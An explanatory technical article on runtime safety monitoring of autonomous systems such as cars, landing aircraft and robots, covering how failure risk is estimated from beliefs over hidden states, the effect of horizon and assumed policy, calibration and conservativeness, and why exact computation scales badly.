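# Estimating the risk of failure while an autonomous system is running

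## What a runtime safety estimate says

A runtime safety estimate is the probability that a vehicle, aircraft or robot will reach an unsafe state within a set time, computed while the system is operating. For example, software on a delivery robot crossing a car park might estimate a 2% chance of a collision in the next five seconds, then 3%, then almost zero once a reversing van has stopped. Engineers call this software a monitor. It turns sensor readings into a risk estimate or an alarm, and other software or a human operator can respond by slowing the system, stopping it or letting it continue.

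Several fields are interested in such estimates. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, checks running systems against formally stated requirements. Control engineers study which states a machine can still get out of safely, and traffic researchers have spent half a century measuring near misses. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* that an exact answer requires reasoning about every possible future, which is generally too complex to do at runtime. Most of the work therefore goes into approximations. Two monitors on the same car can still give very different figures simply because their designers set out to estimate different things.

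### State risk and belief

Suppose first that the monitor has the exact state of the system, meaning its positions, speeds and any other variables that matter. Engineers define an unsafe set, which contains every state that counts as a failure, such as those in which a car touches another vehicle. They choose a horizon T, the period the estimate covers, in seconds or steps. They also fix a policy, the rule the system will use to choose its actions. The state risk r(s) is the probability that the system, starting in state s and following that policy, enters the unsafe set at any time up to T.

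Real monitors rarely have the exact state. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of an aircraft on its final approach while a maintenance vehicle waits near the runway. A perception module on the aircraft reports where the vehicle is, and sometimes gets it wrong, though less often as the aircraft comes closer. A run of such reports does not settle the vehicle's position. It does make some positions likelier than others, and the monitor can keep track of how likely each one is. The result is a belief b, a probability distribution over the states the system may now be in, given its sensor readings. The risk is the average of the state risks, weighted by the belief:

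R = Σₛ b(s) · r(s)

This sum includes uncertainty about the present, through b, and about the future, through r, but the total does not show which one the risk comes from. A risk of 10% may mean that the monitor has identified the state exactly and that there is a 10% chance of a crash from that state. It may also mean that the monitor assigns a 10% probability to a state from which a crash is certain. A better camera would help a great deal in the second case but not in the first.

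Sometimes the probabilities of future events are unknown. For example, nobody may have enough data to say how often the driver of a maintenance vehicle ignores a wait signal. Modellers call such a choice nondeterministic and usually assume the worst. Junges and colleagues compute the weighted sum for every way the open choices could go and take the largest value. The result is an upper bound on the risk, whatever the driver does, rather than a forecast of how often landings like this one fail.

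### Alarms and failure rates

Many monitors give only a verdict on whether a system satisfies or violates a given property. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the basic technique as extracting information from the running system and evaluating its execution against that property. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, notes that runtime monitoring typically yields such qualitative signals and no quantified confidence in a failure probability. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) distinguishes this classical monitoring, which checks what has already happened, from predictive monitoring, which estimates the probability of a violation before it occurs.

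*SENTIL* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring probabilistic requirements, describes an automated vehicle crossing a congested intersection. The vehicle's sideways deviation from its planned path is within the permitted limit, so an alarm triggered only by a violation would not sound until the vehicle swerved or collided. But uncertainty about where pedestrians will walk has lowered the estimated probability of staying collision-free over the next ten seconds to 0.94, below the required 0.99. The vehicle slows down and leaves more room at the side, which brings the probability back above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds.

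A failure rate measured before deployment is also a probability, so it is easily confused with a runtime estimate. If a manufacturer finds that its car crashes once every few million kilometres, that figure averages over empty motorways and crowded crossings, and it doesn't change when a child runs into the road. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (Feng, An and Xu, 2025) compares offline and runtime estimation for the same system and control policy. The offline problem is to find a lower bound on the probability of staying safe that holds from every state in a given starting set. The runtime problem also uses sensor observations, which place the state inside certain smaller sets at certain times. The probability of staying safe, given those observations, can rise or fall as more of them arrive.

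Neither a poor runtime estimate nor a good safety record is evidence against the other, since a car with an excellent record may be half a second from a crash. The runtime estimate adds information about the present situation, but only as much as the sensors pick up. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) describes any runtime monitor as having a concrete history of past observations but only predictions of the future, over a finite horizon.

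### Which event counts as failure

The formula leaves three things open, and engineers have to settle each of them before they can interpret the estimate. The most obvious is which event counts as a failure. For a racing car steered from camera images, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) defines failure as leaving the track within five seconds. Cleaveland and colleagues, who tested their monitor on simulated water tanks, define it as a tank running dry or overflowing within ten steps. For the landing aircraft, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, require a minimum distance from ground traffic at all times, so a near miss counts as a failure. The risk of violating that distance is never lower than the risk of contact, and it is often several times higher. Some definitions also multiply the probability of the event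 by the severity of the harm, so the result is an expected loss.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) formally defines its target as the probability that the system is safe at a particular future step, which differs from the probability that it stays safe until then. A racing car that leaves the track after one second and is back on it after five is safe at the five-second mark, even though it was unsafe earlier. The chance of being unsafe at step k can never exceed the chance of having been unsafe at some point up to step k, so a reader who confuses the two may underestimate the risk. The two chances are equal when the failure can't be undone, as with a crash.

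### How far ahead to look

A prediction horizon can be too short to be useful. In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a review of measures of danger in traffic, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) state that the prediction must reach at least to the end of the manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that brakes at 5 m/s² takes 3 seconds to stop. If sensing, computing and brake response take another half second, the horizon must be at least 3.5 seconds. The car travels 30 m in that time, 7.5 m before it begins to slow and 22.5 m while slowing.

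Suppose a car's monitor estimates the risk of a collision over a horizon of 2.5 seconds, assuming that the car brakes at once. If a parked lorry is 29 m ahead, the car will hit it at about 3 m/s after 2.9 seconds. The estimate is zero, however, because at 2.5 seconds the car is still moving but 1.5 m short of the lorry. The estimate jumps to one only when the lorry is 27.5 m away, and by then even full braking ends in an impact at 5 m/s. With a horizon of 3.5 seconds, the estimate jumps at 30 m, the last point at which the car can stop in time.

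The prediction horizon a monitor needs depends on the policy it assumes the car will follow. If it assumes the car holds its speed, the car would reach a lorry 30 m away in 2 seconds, so a 2-second horizon is just long enough to include the collision. But that estimate doesn't show whether braking could still prevent the collision. A 3.5-second horizon is long enough for both the constant-speed and braking assumptions.

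The same limit applies to distance. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) built an emergency-braking monitor that watches the strip of road the car's body is about to sweep. They size its emergency zone with the sum used above: speed times delay, plus the braking distance, plus a buffer. In simulation, they placed a cylinder at the outer edge of the car's path, on straight roads and on bends, at speeds of up to 30 km/h. A cruder, parallelogram-shaped monitored area detected the cylinder in every trial, but 36.1% of the trials ended in a collision, because on tight bends the cylinder often entered the area only when it was already closer than the braking distance. The 100% detection rate was therefore of little use without a requirement on when the detection had to come. When the monitored strip followed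 the bend, no trial ended in a collision.

Predicting further ahead takes more computation and relies on weaker guesses about what other people will do. The probability of failing at some time within the horizon also can only grow as the horizon gets longer, so an ordinary situation looks alarming if the horizon is long enough.

### What the system is assumed to do

The remaining choice, which policy to assume the system will follow, causes the most confusion. There are at least three options: the system continues with its current plan, begins a particular emergency manoeuvre, or makes the best response available.

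Traffic research mostly starts from the current plan. Westhofen and colleagues understand criticality as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". The best-known measure in this family is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to Hayward in 1972. It is the time until two road users meet if both move as a simple motion model predicts. Time to brake is the longest the driver can wait before braking and still avoid the collision. Time to react is the longest such wait across a set of manoeuvres, for instance braking, steering and accelerating. If the parked lorry in the earlier example is 45 m ahead of the car, the time to collision is 3 seconds and the time to brake is 1 second, since the car can travel 15 m before it needs the remaining 30 m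 to stop.

These measures are times, not probabilities, and they can miss danger. If a model treats vehicles as points moving in straight lines, time to collision is infinite in many scenes at intersections, because two points hardly ever reach exactly the same place at the same time. But the measures show how much depends on the assumed response, and the same is true of probabilities. With the lorry 35 m ahead, the risk is 1 if the car holds its speed and 0 if it brakes now. With the lorry 29 m ahead, the risk is 1 either way. A monitor that reported only the risk under the current plan would report 1 in both cases, even though the driver can still prevent the collision in the first by braking.

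Pan and colleagues give an idea of how far the two can differ across many scenes. They simulated two futures, or rollouts, for each scene. In one, the car kept its speed. In the other, it braked as soon as it could have reacted, with a realistic delay before the brakes took full effect.

| Simulated scenes (200,000 of each) | Collisions without braking | Collisions with the earliest possible braking |
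|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 199,982 | 59,690 |
| Small target crosses the path | 128,503 | 93,840 |

When the car ahead braked, carrying on led to a collision almost every time, and prompt braking prevented 70% of those collisions. In the crossing scenes, prompt braking prevented only 27%, because the monitor could not detect the target until it overlapped the monitored strip, and by then much of the time for stopping had often passed. These percentages apply to the scenes Pan and colleagues chose, with gaps to the car ahead of 0.5 to 15 m, and are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The more general result is that changing the assumed policy can change the estimated risk a great deal.

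The risk estimate under the best possible response is the lowest, since it is the minimum over everything the system could do. It is useful for finding the point after which the system can no longer avoid failure. As a forecast it is optimistic, because it assumes that the system will find the best response and carry it out without error. Where designers have prepared a single emergency manoeuvre and a backup controller is ready to perform it, the risk under that manoeuvre is a more realistic estimate.

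### The gap example

A small model makes this exact. One vehicle follows another, and the gap between them is a whole number of units. At each step the gap shrinks by one with probability 0.2, stays the same with probability 0.5 and grows by one with probability 0.3. Gap 0 means contact, and a run that reaches it has failed, whatever happens afterwards. The horizon is 3 steps. The three probabilities already take the policy into account, because they describe how the gap changes while the following vehicle keeps to its current plan.

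Write rₖ(g) for the probability of reaching gap 0 within k steps from gap g. At gap 0 failure has already happened, so rₖ(0) = 1. With no steps left and a gap above zero, nothing more can go wrong, so r₀(g) = 0. In every other case the next step does one of three things, and the risk is the average of the risks that follow:

rₖ(g) = 0.2 · rₖ₋₁(g−1) + 0.5 · rₖ₋₁(g) + 0.3 · rₖ₋₁(g+1)

Starting from one step and working up to three gives the whole solution.

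| Steps to go | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.362 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0 |

For example, the entry for gap 1 with three steps to go is 0.2 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.04 = 0.362. For gap 2, it is 0.2 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.04 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.08. From gap 3, the system fails only if it loses a unit at all three steps, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. From gap 4, it cannot fail within three steps, so the entry is 0.

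Now let the sensors leave some doubt, with a belief of 0.1 in gap 1, 0.6 in gap 2 and 0.3 in gap 3. The risk is

R = 0.1 · 0.362 + 0.6 · 0.08 + 0.3 · 0.008 = 0.0866

More than 40% of this total comes from gap 1, although the monitor assigns it a probability of only 10%. In safety problems, an unlikely state often contributes much of the risk, and a monitor that kept only the most likely gap would omit that contribution.

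For the same vehicles and the same belief, the risk in this model also depends strongly on the time horizon and on what counts as failure. With a horizon of one step, the risk falls to 0.02. With no time limit, it rises to 0.42, because the probability of ever reaching contact from gap g is (2/3)ᵍ. If the horizon stays at three steps but gap 1 also counts as a failure, as it might under a minimum-distance rule, the risk is 0.34.

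### Calibrated and conservative

A single estimate of 0.0866 is very hard to prove wrong, because it is compatible with the vehicles touching within three steps and with their not touching. We can only judge whether estimates are right by looking at a large number of them together, and there are two standards for doing so.

A monitor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives risk p, a fraction p fail. It is conservative if it does not understate the risk, so that among those cases at most a fraction p fail:

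- Calibrated: P(failure | reported risk = p) = p
- Conservative: P(failure | reported risk = p) ≤ p

Cleaveland and colleagues state both conditions for the probability of safety. Underestimating that probability is the cautious error, so their inequality is reversed. In either form, every calibrated monitor is also conservative, because the second condition allows equality. Both conditions refer to outcomes under the policy assumed in the estimate. If the vehicle brakes because of a warning, the run no longer tests an estimate of what would have happened if it had continued.

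These are statements about averages, so a monitor can pass even if it overstates the risk in half the cases with a given report and understates it in the other half. Skurka and colleagues set a stricter requirement for a cautious monitor. After every possible sequence of observations, it must report at least as much risk as an ideal monitor, which they define as the one whose reports come closest to the true risk, in mean squared error, given what the sensors show.

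To measure how far a monitor is from calibration, researchers sort its past reports into bins, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. If bin j holds nⱼ of the n cases, mⱼ is the average risk reported in it and fⱼ the fraction of its cases that failed, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) · |fⱼ − mⱼ|

The Brier score does without bins. It takes the reported risk pᵢ in each case, sets yᵢ to 1 if that case failed and to 0 if it did not, and averages the squared differences:

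Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both scores. Neither penalizes understating a risk more than overstating it, although understating it is the worse error for safety. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore add a variant of the calibration error that counts only the bins in which the monitor overestimated the probability of safety.

Comparing four monitors on the gap example shows what makes a monitor do well on each score. The comparison covers a very large number of moments, at which the true gap is 1, 2 or 3 in the proportions 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

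| Monitor | Reported risk | Calibration error | Overconfident part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the gap exactly | 0.362, 0.08 or 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0.0696 |
| Has only the proportions | always 0.0866 | 0 | 0 | 0.0791 |
| Always reports danger | always 1 | 0.9134 | 0 | 0.9134 |
| Never reports danger | always 0 | 0.0866 | 0.0866 | 0.0866 |

The monitor that has only the proportions is perfectly calibrated and conservative, but its estimate does not change with the gap. It reports 0.0866 both at gap 1, where the risk is more than four times as high, and at gap 3, where the risk is less than a tenth of that estimate. Calibration does not distinguish this monitor from one that measures the gap. The Brier score does, but only slightly, because the outcome is largely a matter of chance even when the gap is known.

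This remaining uncertainty is a good reason to report probabilities. A monitor that could only output "safe" or "unsafe" would get the most answers right by outputting "safe" at all three gaps. It would be right 91% of the time but would never give a warning. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* also reports experiments that favor probabilities, in which well-calibrated chances were easier to predict than labels over longer horizons.

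A monitor that always estimates the failure rate as 1, the maximum, is conservative. It never understates the risk, so the overconfident part of its error is zero. But it flags every harmless case as well as every dangerous one, so a car that obeyed it would never drive. Because its output never changes, it carries no information about the present state. Less extreme versions of this fault are common in practice. Westhofen and colleagues note that a measure built to overestimate danger will capture all the critical situations but also label many uncritical ones as critical.

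A monitor must therefore be conservative, but being more conservative does not make it better. Among conservative monitors, the better one reports less risk where there is less. Skurka and colleagues accordingly pose their problem as finding, among all the conservative monitors a designer could build, the one closest to the ideal.

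## Why exact prediction takes too long

The table for the gap example has twelve entries, and a phone could compute them in well under a millisecond. A monitor on a real vehicle has to do a far larger calculation and finish it while the answer is still useful. If the calculation took one second longer than the braking example allows, the car would need 45 m to stop instead of 30 m.

Four things make the calculation grow. Possible futures multiply as the prediction horizon lengthens, and possible states multiply with the number of variables. The monitor usually cannot observe the true state, so it has to keep updating a probability distribution over possible states. Other people and machines also make choices whose probabilities are unknown. Hidden states and unknown choices are much harder to handle together than separately.

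### Counting futures

Suppose the traffic around a car can develop in 10 ways at each step, counting every combination of what the other road users do. Over 20 steps there are 10²⁰ possible paths. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years.

It doesn't have to check them one by one. In the gap example, there are 3³ = 27 sequences of moves over three steps. Starting from gap 2, five of these lead to contact, and their probabilities add up to 0.08, which matches the table. Calculating the table didn't require listing any sequences, because the risk depends only on the present gap and the number of steps left. With one step to go, a vehicle at gap 1 has a risk of 0.2 whether it lost its unit of distance on the first step or the second, so one number covers every path through that point.

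This method is called dynamic programming, and it helps more as the horizon gets longer. Over 20 steps, the gap example has about 3.5 billion sequences of moves, but the table needs at most 400 entries, one for each gap from 1 to 20 at each step, because larger gaps can't close in time.

Working with whole paths is sometimes feasible. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes the step-by-step calculation as the prevalent approach and presents an alternative that represents all paths up to the horizon at once, symbolically. The paper's tool, Rubicon, translates a model into input for an inference program called Dice. It scaled better than existing model checkers on selected benchmarks, but the approach depends on the paths sharing enough structure to compress.

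### Counting states

The computation in dynamic programming grows with the number of states rather than the number of paths, so it is fast only if there are few states. The gap is a single variable, but two cars on a road need at least six, because each car has a speed, a position along the road and a position across it. With 100 grid points for each variable, the grid has 100⁶ = 10¹² cells. Storing one risk per cell at 4 bytes takes 4 terabytes, and 20 passes over the grid at a billion cells per second take five and a half hours. Doubling the number of grid points for each variable multiplies the number of cells by 64, and adding a third car multiplies it by a million.

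*Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) points out that memory is a particular problem when computing probabilities. A program that only has to decide whether failure is possible can explore the states as it goes, but current methods for computing the probability have to store the entire state space, along with many numeric values. Engineers can shrink the model by merging states that behave alike, or explore only part of it. Partial exploration works well when a small set of states near the start accounts for most of the probability, but this may not hold when a monitor is looking for rare failures.

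A mobile robot keeps encountering new arrangements of walls and people, so engineers can't do the calculation once and keep the result. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, considers a related calculation, which finds the states from which a robot can still avoid a collision. Repeating it for every newly observed environment requires too much computation, and the grid-based solver works only for robot models with few variables.

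### Hidden states and unknown choices

The landing aircraft from the previous section shows what keeping a belief up to date involves. In the model that Junges and colleagues use, the maintenance vehicle is to the right of the runway, in the middle or to the left, and the aircraft passes through three zones as it approaches. At first the vehicle is on the right. Suppose that by the next step it has moved to the middle with probability 1/2, and that the perception module now reports "middle". The module gives this report with probability 3/4 if the vehicle really is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. The two explanations have probabilities

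- Middle: 1/2 · 3/4 = 9/24
- Right: 1/2 · 1/3 = 4/24

Dividing each by their sum, 13/24, gives a belief of 9/13 for the middle and 4/13 for the right. The monitor repeats this calculation after every report. It stores one number per state, and each update takes one pass over the transitions in the model. This takes little computation or memory for a few thousand states, but on the grid with 10¹² cells the belief would take up another 4 terabytes.

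Exact prediction can also handle unknown choices on their own. Suppose the driver ahead in the gap example may brake at any step, but nobody knows how often. Braking changes the probabilities for that step to 0.5 for a smaller gap, 0.4 for the same gap and 0.1 for a larger one. For each entry in the table, the monitor can compute the average with and without braking and keep the larger, which makes the calculation take about twice as long. The worst-case risk from gap 2 over three steps is then 0.45, compared with 0.08 if the driver never brakes.

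If a model has unknown choices but no probabilities, a monitor with imperfect sensors can keep a list of the states compatible with the readings so far, instead of a belief, and report the highest risk among them. Junges and colleagues show that updating this list also takes one pass over the transitions.

### When both occur together

When a model has both hidden states and unknown choices, one belief can turn into many. In the landing example, the probability that the vehicle is in the middle depends on its driver's choices, which may differ from position to position. After the reports "right", "middle" and "left", one pattern of choices gives a probability of 0.0001 that the vehicle is in the middle. If the driver responds differently on the right-hand side, the probability is about 0.029. The monitor has no basis for preferring either pattern, so it has to keep both beliefs.

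The driver might also choose at random, with any probabilities, which makes the set of possible beliefs infinite. If each belief is a point in space, the possible beliefs fill a solid shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. The risk is a weighted sum, so it is highest at a corner, and a monitor can find the worst case by keeping only the corners.

The number of corners can be huge. Junges and colleagues prove this with a family of models that have 2n + 1 states each. Loosely, imagine a vehicle that is equally likely to be in any of n hangars. In each hangar, the driver would park at either the front or the back, but nobody knows how the driver chooses, and the sensor readings do not help. One possible belief is "at the front, whichever hangar it is". Another is "at the front in the first hangar and at the back in all the others". Each of the 2ⁿ such combinations is a corner.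 With 20 hangars, the model has 41 states and the monitor must track about a million beliefs. With 50 hangars, it has 101 states and the number of beliefs exceeds 10¹⁵.

A monitor cannot always solve this problem by keeping only the beliefs that look most dangerous now. Junges and colleagues also construct models in which each of the 2ⁿ beliefs can become the worst one, depending on what the sensors report next. In these models, whichever belief the monitor drops, some sequence of later readings would make it understate the risk.

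Dropping small probabilities within a belief is no safer. Suppose a monitor assigns a probability of 0.001 to the vehicle being on the runway and rounds it down to zero. If the sensor then gives a reading that it can produce only when the vehicle is on the runway, the correct probability of the vehicle being there rises to 1. But the monitor assigns the reading a probability of zero, because it has ruled out the only state that could produce it. Junges and colleagues give an example of this kind and conclude that there is no upper limit on how far the computed risk can be from the true risk.

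### Solving for one history at a time

These results concern monitors that carry a set of beliefs forward from one reading to the next. Junges and colleagues avoid the set altogether by going back to the full sequence of readings each time a new one arrives. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Split any state that can produce several different readings, so that each state in the model produces exactly one.
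2. Unroll the model along the observed sequence, with a separate copy of the states for each reading. From each state in the last copy, add a transition to "failure" with a probability equal to that state's risk, and a transition to "safe" with the remaining probability.
3. Wherever a path would produce a reading that differs from the observed one, send it back to the start.
4. Find the highest probability of reaching "failure" that any pattern of choices can achieve.

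Sending the mismatches back has the same effect as simulating the system over and over and throwing away every run that does not match the readings. The landing example shows why this gives the right answer. Count the vehicle being in the middle as failure, and let x be the probability of ending there. On each attempt, a run matches the report "middle" and ends in the middle with probability 9/24. It matches and ends on the right with probability 4/24. The other 11/24 of the probability goes back to the start, where the chance of ending in the middle is x again. So

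x = 9/24 + 11/24 · x

which gives x = 9/13, the same as the belief computed earlier.

The last step is a standard problem that linear programming can solve in time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of readings. It doesn't require listing the beliefs, because one choice for each state at each step is enough to describe the worst case. The 2ⁿ therefore comes from tracking beliefs and is not inherent in the problem. Skurka and colleagues reuse the unrolling for models whose probabilities they know only to within an interval.

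The monitor's task is also easier because the readings have already happened, so it has only one sequence to deal with. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) addresses the harder problem of proving before deployment that a small, fixed monitor raises the right alarms on every sequence it could meet. In the paper's toy example, a car's sensor can recognize a dry road but can't tell an icy road from having left the road. After the readings "dry, icy, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 13/22. With an alarm threshold of 0.25 and up to three readings, a monitor that sounds an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct for that model. Computing the risk for one sequence is easy, but checking a monitor against all of them is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's prototype still produced monitors that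 are provably correct on 10²² sequences.

### Running times

Junges and colleagues built both methods on Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker, and ran them on one core of a laptop. The belief-tracking monitor kept only the corners, and the unrolling monitor used an exact solver. For each model, they simulated 50 runs of up to 500 readings. The monitor had one second to return a risk after each reading, and a run counted as a timeout if it took longer. The table shows how many of the 50 runs were still going after 100 and 500 readings.

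| Model | States | Tracking: 100 / 500 readings | Unrolling: 100 / 500 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft | 20,910 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Landing aircraft, two-state sensor | 20,232 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| The same, larger | 41,820 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 11 |
| Robot avoiding another whose intended direction is hidden | 377,101 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 45 |
| Robot that sees another only at close range | 2,161 | 1 / 1 | 50 / 49 |

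How well tracking works depends more on how many states are consistent with the readings than on how many states the model has. Tracking never timed out on the model with 377,101 states, but it completed only one run on the model with 2,161. When a robot can see another only at close range, the other could be in many positions while it is out of view. In the simpler landing model, the driver's choices hardly affect the belief, so the monitor never had to store more than seven beliefs at once.

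When tracking worked, it usually took about 0.01 seconds per reading, regardless of the length of the run. Unrolling slows down as the history gets longer because its memory use grows with every reading. On the larger model with the two-state sensor, unrolling took 0.14 seconds on average and 0.33 seconds at worst after 100 readings, but 39 of the 50 runs had timed out by the 500th reading. An iterative solver completed all 50 runs, but on the robot with the limited view it timed out in 15 runs, compared with one for the exact solver.

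*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) explains why iterative solvers are slow and can be inaccurate on this problem. Each transition back to the start creates a loop. If the observed readings had a probability of one in a million, a run goes round the loop about a million times before it produces those readings. An iterative solver then needs roughly 700,000 iterations to halve its error, and if it stops when the result has almost stopped changing, it stops much too early. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the restart method gave wrong answers on 171 of the paper's 318 benchmarks.

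Their replacement has no loops. It starts from a threshold λ and asks whether any pattern of choices makes this quantity positive:

P(failure and matching readings) − λ · P(matching readings)

If the quantity is positive, the risk is above λ. In the landing example the two probabilities are 9/24 and 13/24, so the quantity is 9/24 − λ × 13/24. It is about 0.10 for λ = 0.5 and about −0.03 for λ = 0.75, so the risk is between 0.5 and 0.75. Halving the interval 20 times locates the risk to within one part in a million. Each check needs little more than one backward pass, because time only moves forward in an unrolled model.

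Češka and colleagues also reran some of the 2021 monitoring experiments, with runs of 250 readings. On a landing model with the two-state sensor, the average time for a whole run fell from 21.7 seconds to 0.42, or less than 2 milliseconds per reading. For the robot with the limited view, it fell from 17.6 seconds to 0.86. Some of the gain came from preparing the model better, since the restart method took 6.7 seconds on the landing model with the same preparation. The fast times are for checking the risk against a threshold, which is enough for a monitor to raise an alarm.

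### How far the claim holds

Cleaveland and colleagues object that unrolling requires the model checker to run while the system is operating. This is no longer much of a drawback for models like the ones above, which take 2 milliseconds per reading. Many small models can be checked at runtime, though large ones are still too complex.

Exact prediction still takes too long for large models. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states is exponential in the number of variables. A model of an aircraft and one ground vehicle on a coarse grid is manageable, but a model of a junction with six cars and a few pedestrians is too large unless engineers leave out most of the detail.

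Faster hardware can handle larger problems, but it doesn't change how quickly the computation grows with problem size. Weekly and Bayen (2026) acknowledge this in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, which presents their graphics-card solver for a worst-case version of the problem. A computer a thousand times faster, with a thousand times the memory, can handle a thousand times as many cells. With 100 grid points per variable, that allows one more variable but not two. If each step has 10 possible outcomes, the same computer can list paths that are three steps longer.

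### Exact for the model

Even if a monitor has time for the full calculation, its answer is exact only for the model, which may not match the real system. In the gap example, the risk from gap 2 is exactly 0.08 if the gap shrinks with probability 0.2 at each step and stays the same with probability 0.5. If the real probabilities are 0.25 and 0.45, the risk is 0.119, so the calculated risk is too low by about a third.

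An error of this size is easy to make. An engineer who records 100 steps and sees the gap shrink in 20 of them would put 0.2 in the model, but the data are also compatible with 0.25. Cleaveland and colleagues raise the same concern about models learned from data in general, because finite data make it difficult to guarantee anything about how the real system relates to the model.

Assuming the worst about unknown choices protects only against choices that are in the model. The upper bound for the landing aircraft holds only if the driver does something the model allows. If a second vehicle comes out from behind a hangar and the model has only one, the bound does not apply. The model also includes the perception module's error rates, which may be much higher in fog than on the day they were measured.

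In the gap example, an approximate method that came within 0.01 of the exact answer would add far less error than the misjudged probability did. If it also ran a hundred times faster, engineers could use the time saved to add variables to the model, or to repeat the calculation with several values of the probabilities they are unsure about.

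## Computing risks in advance and looking them up

Much of the risk calculation does not depend on the sensor readings. In the gap example, the risks of 0.362, 0.08 and 0.008 at gaps 1, 2 and 3 depend only on the transition probabilities and the horizon. Engineers can compute them once, before the vehicle goes on the road, and store them in a table. While driving, the monitor only weights the stored risks by its belief. With the belief used earlier, this takes three multiplications and gives the exact answer, 0.0866.

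A monitor that looked up only the most likely gap would report 0.08. This is close to the full sum here, but the difference can be much larger. If the belief were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the most likely gap would still be 2 and the monitor would still report 0.08, but the full sum would be 0.143.

### Building the table

Real distances and speeds vary continuously, so a table cannot have an entry for every state. Engineers first have to replace the real system with an abstraction, a simpler, finite model that stands in for it. Cleaveland and colleagues do this in four steps:

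1. Divide the range of each variable into intervals, so that every combination of intervals forms a cell. A cell counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state.
2. Add a transition from one cell to another if at least one state in the first can reach the second in a single step. Where several transitions are possible, leave the choice between them open.
3. Simulate the sensors and the state estimator, record how far their estimates are from the true state, and add the frequencies of these errors to the model.
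4. For every cell and every control command, use a probabilistic model checker to find the highest risk that any pattern of open choices can produce, and store it.

The table includes the control command because the monitor knows which one the controller is about to send. If b(s) is the belief, c(s) the cell that contains state s, u the next command and r̂ the stored risk, the monitor reports

R = Σₛ b(s) · r̂(c(s), u)

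Unknown choices can turn one belief into millions, as the previous section described. This method avoids the problem by dealing with unknown choices only in the table, where the model checker uses the worst case. The belief comes from the system's ordinary state estimator, which keeps a single distribution.

Taking the worst case protects against understating the risk, but it can overstate the risk when cells are wide. Suppose an engineer saves space in the gap example by putting gaps 1 and 2 in one cell and gaps 3 and 4 in another. In the first cell, the worst case is gap 1, which leads to contact with probability 0.2. Otherwise the gap stays at 1 or grows to 2, both in the same cell, so the worst case at the next step is gap 1 again. Over three steps, the estimated risk is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

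| Gap | Exact risk | Stored risk with two gaps per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.362 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.104 |

With the usual belief, the monitor would now report 0.7 · 0.488 + 0.3 · 0.104 = 0.373, more than four times the exact risk. This estimate is conservative, but a vehicle that acted on it would often brake unnecessarily. Narrower cells lower the estimate but require a larger table.

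### When the estimate is conservative

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the monitor does not understate the risk if two main assumptions hold. The model must be conservative, meaning that the stored risk is at least the real risk for every state and command. The state estimator must be calibrated, meaning that when it gives a state a probability of p, the system is in that state a fraction p of the time. The proof also makes the more technical assumption that, once the true state is known, the monitor's report adds no information about whether the system will fail.

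The proof is short. Take all the moments at which the monitor reports a risk of R. The fraction of them that end in failure is

Σₛ P(s | R) · r(s)

Calibration lets us replace P(s | R) with b(s). Since the real risk r(s) is also never higher than the stored risk, the sum cannot exceed R.

An exact table does not correct errors in the belief. Suppose the estimator gives the three gaps probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, but they occur in the proportions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The monitor then reports a risk of 0.0866, while the true risk is 0.115.

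The paper's definition of calibration is also slightly too weak for the proof, because it treats each state separately, which lets errors cancel. An estimator might give gap 1 a probability of 0.1 on both straight roads and bends, when the correct probability is 0 on straight roads and 0.2 on bends. If the two kinds of road are equally common, the estimator is calibrated for gap 1, but the monitor can still understate the risk on every bend. The proof requires the whole belief to be calibrated, meaning that among all the moments with the same belief, each state occurs as often as that belief implies.

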